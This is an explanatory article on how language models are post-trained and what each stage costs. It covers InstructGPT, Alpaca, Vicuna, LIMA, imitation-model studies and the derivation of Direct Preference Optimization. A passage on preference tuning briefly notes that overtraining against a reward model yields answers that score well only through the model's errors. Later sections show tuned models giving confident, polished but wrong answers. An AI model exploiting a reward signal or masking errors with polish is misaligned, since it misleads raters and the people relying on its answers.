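# Cheap Post-Training and Who Can Build Capable, Polished AI Assistants

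## From base model to assistant: the stages of training and what they cost

Post-training turns a general text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. The text predictor is a large language model, a neural network that estimates what comes next in a stretch of text. It has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first train it on trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, and all the training after that is post-training.

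Pretraining a strong base model takes more computing power than most organisations can pay for. Post-training was also once limited to large laboratories, because it relied on teams of paid writers and raters and on expertise that few people had. Since then, companies and universities have published their training methods, several firms have released open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and train further), and AI models have begun to write much of the training data that people once wrote. A university group or a small company can now make an assistant whose answers read much like those of the leading ones, but it is harder to tell whether it is as capable. That question matters to the companies that train the strongest models and to lawmakers who classify models by the amount of computing used to train them.

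### Completing a text and answering a question

A base model continues whatever text it receives. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) compares two models' responses to the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI made from that base model, treats the line as a question. It names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

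Base models can also fail to answer a request at all. Fortune (2022) reported that if a user asked GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well write more requests of the same kind. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts how the text would continue on a random web page, which could plausibly be a list of similar exercises. The post-trained version, InstructGPT, answered that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

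### Three kinds of post-training

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other AI models write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or piece of a word) in these answers. The arithmetic is the same as in pretraining, but the model trains on far less text. Afterwards, the model answers in the form of the examples.

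Preference tuning uses judgements about answers instead of example answers, because people can often tell which of two answers is better when they could not easily write the ideal one. In the original method, a second network, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose. Equal scores mean even odds, and with the usual formula a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being chosen. The language model then writes new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model only approximates human taste, and too much training against it produces answers that score well only because of its errors. Later methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, do not use a separate reward model.

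Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. The model makes several attempts at a mathematics problem or coding task, and the program compares each result with the known answer or runs tests on it. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce, so the method needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. It also needs a lot of computing, because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from.

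### Counting the compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the estimate that most of the field still uses. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

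training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, that gives 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. *UberWeb* (2026) lists this figure for a Llama model of that size. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, only the active parameters go into the formula.

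Converting FLOP into dollars requires a price per chip-hour and an estimate of how much of their peak speed the chips reach. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes Nvidia A100 chips at $1.50 an hour, running at 40% of peak speed, and estimates that pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000. Under the same assumptions, pretraining the 8-billion-parameter model above would cost about $2.4 million, and one pass of supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 example answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $16. Real bills are higher because developers make several passes, try many settings and lose some runs to faults. Still, the difference of five orders of magnitude between the two stages explains why fine-tuning became widely affordable before pretraining.

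Reinforcement learning fits the formula less well. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token before any training on it begins, and checking it may take more. The chips also do less useful work per hour, so a FLOP of reinforcement learning costs more than a FLOP of pretraining. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5–20% of peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15–35% in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning.

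### InstructGPT

The idea that a small amount of tuning can matter more than a large increase in model size goes back to an OpenAI experiment, reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers tuned GPT-3 models of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters with the help of about 40 contractors. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 prompts with no human answers.

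Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when the researchers put worked examples before GPT-3's prompts. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because the prompts came from customers who were already using an early version of it. But the results changed little when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and with raters who had produced none of the training data.

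They also published the compute for each stage at the largest size, in petaflop/s-days. One such unit is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

| Stage, 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (GPT-3) | 3,640 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 60 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |

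*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the pretraining compute of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 2.38 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/130 of that used for the model it beat after tuning. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks OpenAI's customers wanted done, tuning existing models was a better investment than training bigger ones. However, Türkoğlu (2026) points out in *Large Language Models* that the compute figures leave out the contractors' work, so they are not the full cost of post-training.

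### How recipes changed from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's sequence of example answers, reward model and reinforcement learning was the standard recipe for about two years. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces what followed. Meta put Llama 2 through repeated rounds of preference training in 2023, and Llama 3 through six rounds with simpler methods in 2024. In November 2024, Tülu 3 set out an open three-step recipe: supervised fine-tuning, Direct Preference Optimization, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term its developers coined. Datasets also grew, by Lambert's count, from roughly 10,000 instruction examples for InstructGPT to about a million for Tülu 3.

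In *The state of post-training in 2025*, a January 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert guessed that Meta's spending on post-training rose from well under $1 million for the first LLaMA to $10–20 million for Llama 2 and more than $50 million for Llama 3.1, with most of the money going to staff and data. But he also estimated that a single human preference judgement costs $5–20, while the same judgement from an AI model costs less than one cent. A group that accepted AI judgements could therefore avoid the largest expense, although even Tülu 3, which bought no human data, cost over $1 million by his estimate.

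Then reinforcement learning became the main expense. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made it central to training its R1 model in January 2025. At about the same time, Lambert estimated that post-training could take 40% or more of all compute for models like OpenAI's o1, which reason at length before they answer. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), Cursor, which makes coding software, spent more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 than had gone into pretraining the base model.

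In many 2026 recipes, developers train a specialist model for each field and then merge the specialists, because training one model on mathematics, code and long computer tasks together eventually improves one skill while making another worse. They merge them by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of others (the teachers). In the version that Lambert and Timbers describe, the student writes its own attempts, and training moves its prediction at every token towards that of the relevant specialist. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi introduced the method in January 2026. DeepSeek's V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra have since used it with ten or more specialists, while Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 stayed closer to R1's pattern.

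Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million in compute for the larger model, Pro, and $0.9 million for the smaller, Flash. This stage followed only a short round of supervised fine-tuning. In each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, averaging more than 100,000 tokens per attempt. For Pro, generating the attempts took 44% of the money, training on them another 44%, and grading them the rest. Pro's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during the run.

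The $2.6 million is still only about a tenth of the estimated cost of pretraining. Pro has 42 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, which takes about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or $25 million at the A100 rate used above. The comparison is rough, since Xiaomi's chips and prices may differ. But a tenth is a much larger share than InstructGPT's 1.6%, and a university group that could easily afford supervised fine-tuning could not afford millions of dollars. Post-training is cheap if it means fine-tuning on example answers or preference tuning with AI judgements, but not if it includes large-scale reinforcement learning, where the leading companies have put their effort.

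### Polish and capability

Raters judged InstructGPT by reading its answers. This captures polish, meaning the format, tone, fluency and length of an answer, and whether it follows the instruction. Capability is what a model gets right when someone checks the result. A model's polish and capability can differ, and Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark results, here without worked examples in the prompt, show by how much.

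| Test | GPT-3, 1.3 billion | InstructGPT, 1.3 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation), % correct | 54.9 | 55.2 | 78.1 |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), F1 score | 52.0 | 45.5 | 64.3 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic), F1 score | 17.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| French to English translation, BLEU score | 30.7 | 25.8 | 38.9 |

The small model that raters preferred scored far below the large one on all four tests. Tuning had left it level with its base model on the first test and lowered its score on the other three. These results don't make the raters wrong. More than half of what OpenAI's customers asked for was free writing and brainstorming, where much of an answer's value is in how it is written, and an answer that ignores the request is useless however capable the model is. Tuning also brought some verifiable gains. When the answer had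 to come from a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up details 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

A polished answer can also hide a mistake. The researchers asked the largest InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. Its answer treated the premise as true, gave several theories, attributed one to unnamed experts, and ended by noting the lack of hard evidence. GPT-3's answer to the same question was obvious nonsense about enlightenment and smelly feet.

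How much post-training can add new capabilities, rather than bring out what a model learned in pretraining, is still disputed. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described its procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because training with less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining could not teach the model much more. Lambert takes a similar view of the early recipes but leaves the question open for large-scale reinforcement learning.

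Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning in small language models trained on chess games and then on chess puzzles. Reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of puzzles a model solved on the first try. The share solved at least once in 16 tries hardly changed for the larger models, which suggests that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. On hard puzzles, however, it also made some correct moves more likely that had been almost absent, along with some wrong ones. The best way to divide a compute budget depended on its size. For the smallest model in that comparison, the ideal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Chess has exact answers and a tiny vocabulary, so these percentages will not apply to assistants, but the results count against the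 view that post-training only changes style.

The nine cases that follow range from a chatbot that cost a few hundred dollars to laws in the European Union, California and New York. For each, we ask how much capability and how much polish a modest budget buys, and whether the people comparing, selling or regulating these models can tell the difference.

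## Alpaca, Vicuna and the Berkeley test of imitation models

InstructGPT relied on paid contractors and on a base model that OpenAI kept to itself. In the spring of 2023, two academic teams made chatbots without either. They trained LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta had just released to researchers, on text generated by OpenAI's assistants. Each chatbot cost a few hundred dollars, and early tests placed both close to the assistants they copied. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, then tested whether such copies had gained the originals' capability as well as their polish.

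### Two chatbots for a few hundred dollars

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model made at Stanford University. The team started with 175 instructions and answers that people had written for an earlier project. They used these as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model related to ChatGPT, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, which cost less than $500 in OpenAI's fees. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100.

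Five student authors compared Alpaca with its teacher, text-davinci-003, by reading pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote each one. The prompts were everyday requests, such as writing an email. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This is weak evidence that the models were equally good, because the judges had built one of them and, with only 179 comparisons, the true rate of preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. The students also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city has not been since 1974. They allowed only academic use of the model, partly because OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs.

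Vicuna followed 17 days later and was trained on real conversations. LMSYS, the group that made it, reported in its announcement, *Vicuna* (2023), that it had collected about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. Fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took one day on eight A100 chips and cost about $300. That is 192 chip-hours, compared with 135,000 for pretraining the same model. The team got the conversations for free because OpenAI had already paid to produce ChatGPT's answers.

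The team used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to compare pairs of answers to 80 questions and score each answer out of 10. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, so the team credited Vicuna with "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in its announcement. The asterisk marked a note describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as highly as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions. But the 90% figure overstates Vicuna's quality, because GPT-4 gave high scores to almost everything. Even the untuned LLaMA scored 74% of Vicuna's total when GPT-4 compared those two.

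The team soon published a more careful study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). On its new set of 80 two-part questions, Vicuna averaged 6.39 out of 10 and GPT-3.5 7.94, which lowers the ratio to 80%. The gap depended heavily on the subject. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5% of its comparisons with other models and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%. In mathematics, the figures were 18.0% and 63.8%. As a judge, GPT-4 sometimes marked a wrong answer to an elementary problem as correct, although it could solve the problem when asked separately.

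### What the Berkeley group measured

Results like Vicuna's persuaded many people in the technology industry that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested that belief in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* by training their own imitation models. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. Their broad training set combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. They varied the amount of training text from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

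For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared pairs of answers to 255 prompts, with one answer from ChatGPT and one from an imitation model. Three workers judged each pair. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out programming questions because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably.

They then gave the models four tests with known answers: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions), HumanEval (small programming tasks) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Broad imitation did not raise the score on any of them and lowered it on some. The researchers also tried targeted imitation, in which all the training examples resembled the test. For Natural Questions, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers. For news summaries,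 they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 other passages.

| Model | Imitation data | Natural Questions, % correct | News summaries, ROUGE-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | none | 17 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | broad | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | targeted | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | none | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | broad | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | targeted | 27 | 33.6 |
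| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

On factual questions, broad imitation widened the 11-point gap between the larger LLaMA and ChatGPT, while targeted imitation closed 7 of those points. Part of both changes may come from the form of the answers, because the test counts only exact matches with the expected words, which favours models trained to give short answers over those trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a conflict between the conversational training data and the benchmarks. Summaries, scored with ROUGE-1 on the words they share with a reference summary, improved even with broad data. For the smaller model, broad data helped almost as much as targeted data.

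Adding more imitation data did not help. Crowd workers' ratings levelled off early, and benchmark scores stayed flat or fell as the data grew from 20 to 150 million tokens. Larger base models scored higher on all four benchmarks and got better ratings from crowd workers and GPT-4. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters added 5 points on Natural Questions after either kind of imitation. The comparison across models does not isolate the effect of size, because GPT-2 was four years older than LLaMA and differed from it in other ways. Gudibande and colleagues used size as a proxy for the general quality of a base model, and concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models than from copying ChatGPT.

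The first version of Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues' *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) put this more bluntly. It called imitation "a false promise" that could close the gap only with "an unwieldy amount of imitation data" or a better base model. The published version kept the title but acknowledged that imitation is useful for teaching a model to follow instructions and avoid toxic language.

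### Why the raters missed the errors

One prompt was a question about how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are reinforcement learning methods. REINFORCE adjusts a model's behaviour using the rewards it collects, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Actor-critic methods add a second network, the critic, which estimates how well the model is doing and makes the learning signal steadier. ChatGPT's answer explained this mostly correctly, in an opening paragraph, a numbered list and a closing summary.

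The imitation model's answer had the same three parts and confident tone as ChatGPT's, but it was wrong throughout. Its errors included the claims that REINFORCE "uses a separate critic for each action", when REINFORCE has no critic, and that actor-critic methods learn "the policy and actor simultaneously", when the actor is the policy. A specialist would notice these errors at once, but a crowd worker who does not know the subject would see two well-organised answers with the right vocabulary and have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's.

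Gudibande and colleagues measured how closely the imitation models matched ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time. Training on 20 million tokens of imitation data raised this to 50%, and 150 million tokens raised it to 81%, close to the 83% rate for a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% with the first 20 million tokens. More imitation data therefore kept bringing the style closer to ChatGPT's, even though it did not improve accuracy over the same range. When GPT-4 judged the answers, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more.

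The LMSYS team's own benchmark results agree with this for small datasets but not for large ones.

| Model | Fine-tuning tokens | MMLU, % correct | GPT-4's rating, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna, 7 billion, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
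| Vicuna, 13 billion, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 70.0 | 7.94 |

Training on about 3,000 selected conversations brought GPT-4's rating of the smaller Vicuna to its final level but barely changed the model's MMLU score. Training on the full set raised the MMLU score by almost 10 more points but did not improve the rating. More imitation data did improve a measured ability in this case, unlike in the Berkeley group's tests. Even so, the larger Vicuna closed only about a fifth of the MMLU gap between LLaMA and GPT-3.5.

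Differences in training settings may explain part of the two groups' disagreement. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Gudibande and colleagues report a rate of 0.002, 200 times the starting rate in *LIMA*, another LLaMA experiment from the same month. High rates can damage what a model already knows, so some of the losses at Berkeley may have come from the training procedure rather than from imitation.

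### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The Berkeley group argued that modest fine-tuning teaches a model to bring out what it already knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called a similar idea the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for post-training.

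The researchers, most of them at Meta, collected 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA for 15 passes over the set. At the A100 prices assumed earlier, the computing would cost about $15. The main expense was the researchers' labor in choosing and writing the examples, which they described as hard to scale up.

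Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of Alpaca that the team trained from the same base model on all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. In separate tests on a smaller LLaMA, training on sixteen times as many examples from one source did not affect ChatGPT's grades for the answers, but filtering the examples for quality did.

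The most persuasive evidence came from conversation. LIMA's 1,000 training examples each had only one exchange, and in longer chats the model failed in 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, failures dropped to 1 in 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so it must have learned most of that skill in pretraining.

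All these results depend on a person or model judging the answers. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) therefore repeated the LIMA recipe and checked whether the answers were correct. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these same problems using the LIMA team's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model.

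The same researchers separated errors of form from errors of reasoning. After 100 examples, models had mostly stopped making mistakes in format, as the hypothesis predicts. Their reasoning and arithmetic kept improving as the number of examples grew into the thousands. Across several model families and tasks, accuracy *P* followed a power law in the number of examples *D*:

*P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*)

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. If it were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by about 1.6. Such a curve has no point at which a small set is "enough", but each further gain needs many more examples than the last. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) raises the related objection that success with a few examples shows that post-training can be superficial to some degree, but not how much of it is.

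Part of this dispute is about words, since the original hypothesis did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition that measures information. They ask how long a computer program must be to reach a given score on a task, when the program may use a model's parameters for free:

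C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given model θ

The program can contain a prompt, a few training examples or a small set of extra parameters. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work and treated their lengths as upper limits on it.

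For some tasks the programs were very short. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, when none of the pretrained models in the study had reached 30% without help. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. This accounts for both sides' results, because a little information produces most of the improvement and the rest requires far more.

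In these experiments, post-training made existing performance much easier to reach, with programs of about a kilobyte where a pretrained model had needed megabytes or gigabytes. It also raised the best GSM8K score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%, which is more than a change of format. The developers had included the benchmark's training problems in SmolLM3's post-training data, so its gain elsewhere may be smaller. These results are consistent with a weak form of the hypothesis, that pretraining supplies most of what a cheap recipe can bring out, but they contradict the strong form, that post-training adds only style.

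### What has held up by 2026

The Berkeley group's finding about raters has held up best. Raghavendra and colleagues saw the same failure with a newer judge, and Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, later began to correct its ratings for style. The finding about base models has also held up. When Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same data, the models that were better at a task before fine-tuning stayed better at every amount of data.

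The group's doubts about copying problem-solving ability have held up less well. Its experiments used ordinary chat answers, whereas DeepSeek-R1's distilled models later made large gains in mathematics by training on long worked solutions from a stronger model. This training resembles the targeted imitation that worked at Berkeley more than the broad imitation that failed. Gudibande and colleagues had also warned that better data collection, or reinforcement learning with help from the teacher, might change their result.

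The drop in scores after imitation is a wider problem, which recent experiments help explain. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) varied which model phrased the training answers while keeping their content the same. GPT-4.1 wrote answers meant to give the student, Qwen3.5-4B, a new trait, such as concern for animal welfare. Either GPT-4.1 or the student then rewrote them. Training on the student's versions preserved more of its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, but GPT-4.1's versions instilled the trait more strongly.

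Rewrites by Anthropic's stronger Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while rewrites by Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative of the student, did about as little harm as the student's own. De la Fuente and Conmy concluded that how closely the rewrites match the student's usual writing matters more than the teacher's ability. The students in these experiments had already been through post-training, whereas LLaMA, the student in the 2023 cases, was a base model with no trained way of reasoning to lose.

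Wrong answers in the training data cannot be the whole explanation either. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on science problems and kept only correct solutions. Training on solutions from the teacher model alone lowered its GPQA-Diamond score by 5.11%, while training on solutions the teacher and student wrote together raised it by 2.72%. Asking the teacher to imitate the student's style did not prevent the drop, though the final answers looked alike to human readers.

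Other experiments also suggest that a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced weaker students than one with 32 billion. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the best of several teachers, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 on the CL-bench benchmark, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the group. A middling teacher produced the best student, which scored 22.8. Kimi K3's student reasoned at about the same length as its teacher, with a median of 4,109 tokens compared with 3,764. As in the Berkeley test, the student had copied how its teacher's answers looked without matching how well they worked.

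The damage can be largely avoided or reversed. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate avoids much of it. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), mild fine-tuning raised a model's GSM8K score from 44.8% to 51.2% with almost no loss elsewhere, while aggressive fine-tuning cut its MMLU score from 43.6% to 36.4% and also made its mathematics worse. De la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of the lost GPQA score in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, by mixing its own answers to unrelated questions into the training data. Using Sonnet's answers to the same questions did not restore the score.

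Loss of ability is also less of a problem when the teacher and student share a base model. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) reports experiments in which such students matched specialist teachers through fine-tuning on the teachers' outputs. A company merging its own specialist models can easily start from a shared base model, but a small developer copying ChatGPT or Claude cannot, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the base models behind them.

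## Zephyr and Direct Preference Optimization

Alpaca, Vicuna and LIMA all stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so their training data contained only answers to imitate. Preference tuning adds answers to avoid, but in early 2023 few groups outside the large companies could make it work. Two publications that year changed this. Researchers at Stanford University showed how to do preference tuning without a reward model or reinforcement learning, and a team based partly at Tsinghua University released a large collection of answers rated by GPT-4 rather than people. In October 2023, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used both the method and the data to train a small assistant called Zephyr-7B.

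### From a reward model to a single loss

InstructGPT's method trains a reward model, then uses it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The second stage usually uses an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which changes the language model in small steps. A typical setup keeps four networks in memory: the language model, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and a critic that predicts the reward model's scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure as complex and often unstable.

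Their alternative, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), starts from the same goal. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives to answer y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) the probability under the frozen copy, and r(x, y) the reward. Training should find the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second penalizes the model for moving away from the frozen copy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers the model writes, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The constant β sets the size of the penalty.

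The two terms can be merged. For any one prompt, the objective equals

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ q), with q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in q add up to 1. Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when π equals q, so the best possible model is q itself:

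π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Suppose the frozen copy gives two answers equal probability, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. The best model makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely as the other when β = 0.1, but only 1.2 times as likely when β = 0.5.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real model, because the sum covers every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues therefore solved the equation for the reward:

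r(x, y) = β log[π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

They put this into the Bradley-Terry model, the formula by which a one-point lead in reward gives an answer a 73% chance of winning. It says that the preferred answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains depends only on probabilities that a language model can compute. With the model in training, π_θ, in place of the best one, the loss for one pair is

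L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger for pairs the model still ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of texts better than PPO and did at least as well on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

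### One pair in numbers

One example is a question about a company that spends $8,000 on software in one year and half as much the next. The preferred answer gives the total as $12,000 and the rejected one as $16,000. The table uses β = 0.1 and invented log-probabilities, which are large negative numbers because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

| Stage | Log-probability, preferred | Log-probability, rejected | Lead in reward | Predicted chance that preferred wins | Loss |
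|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −42 | −40 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| After training, case A | −40 | −48 | 1.0 | 73% | 0.31 |
| After training, case B | −45 | −55 | 1.2 | 77% | 0.26 |

Before training, the model is the same as its frozen copy, so the lead is zero even though the model gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the preferred one. In case A, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 2 and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 8, so the lead is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1.0.

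Case B has a lower loss than case A, even though its preferred answer is now 20 times less likely than before training. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training can lower the loss by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that this also happens in real runs. In one run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model, the gap widened while the preferred answers could still become less likely.

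### AI feedback and Zephyr-7B

DPO removed the reward model but still needed preference data. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected it from GPT-4. For each of 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, four models wrote answers, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from Alpaca to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave a reason for each score. This gave about 340,000 possible pairs, nearly three times as many as in the largest human-labelled set in the paper's comparison.

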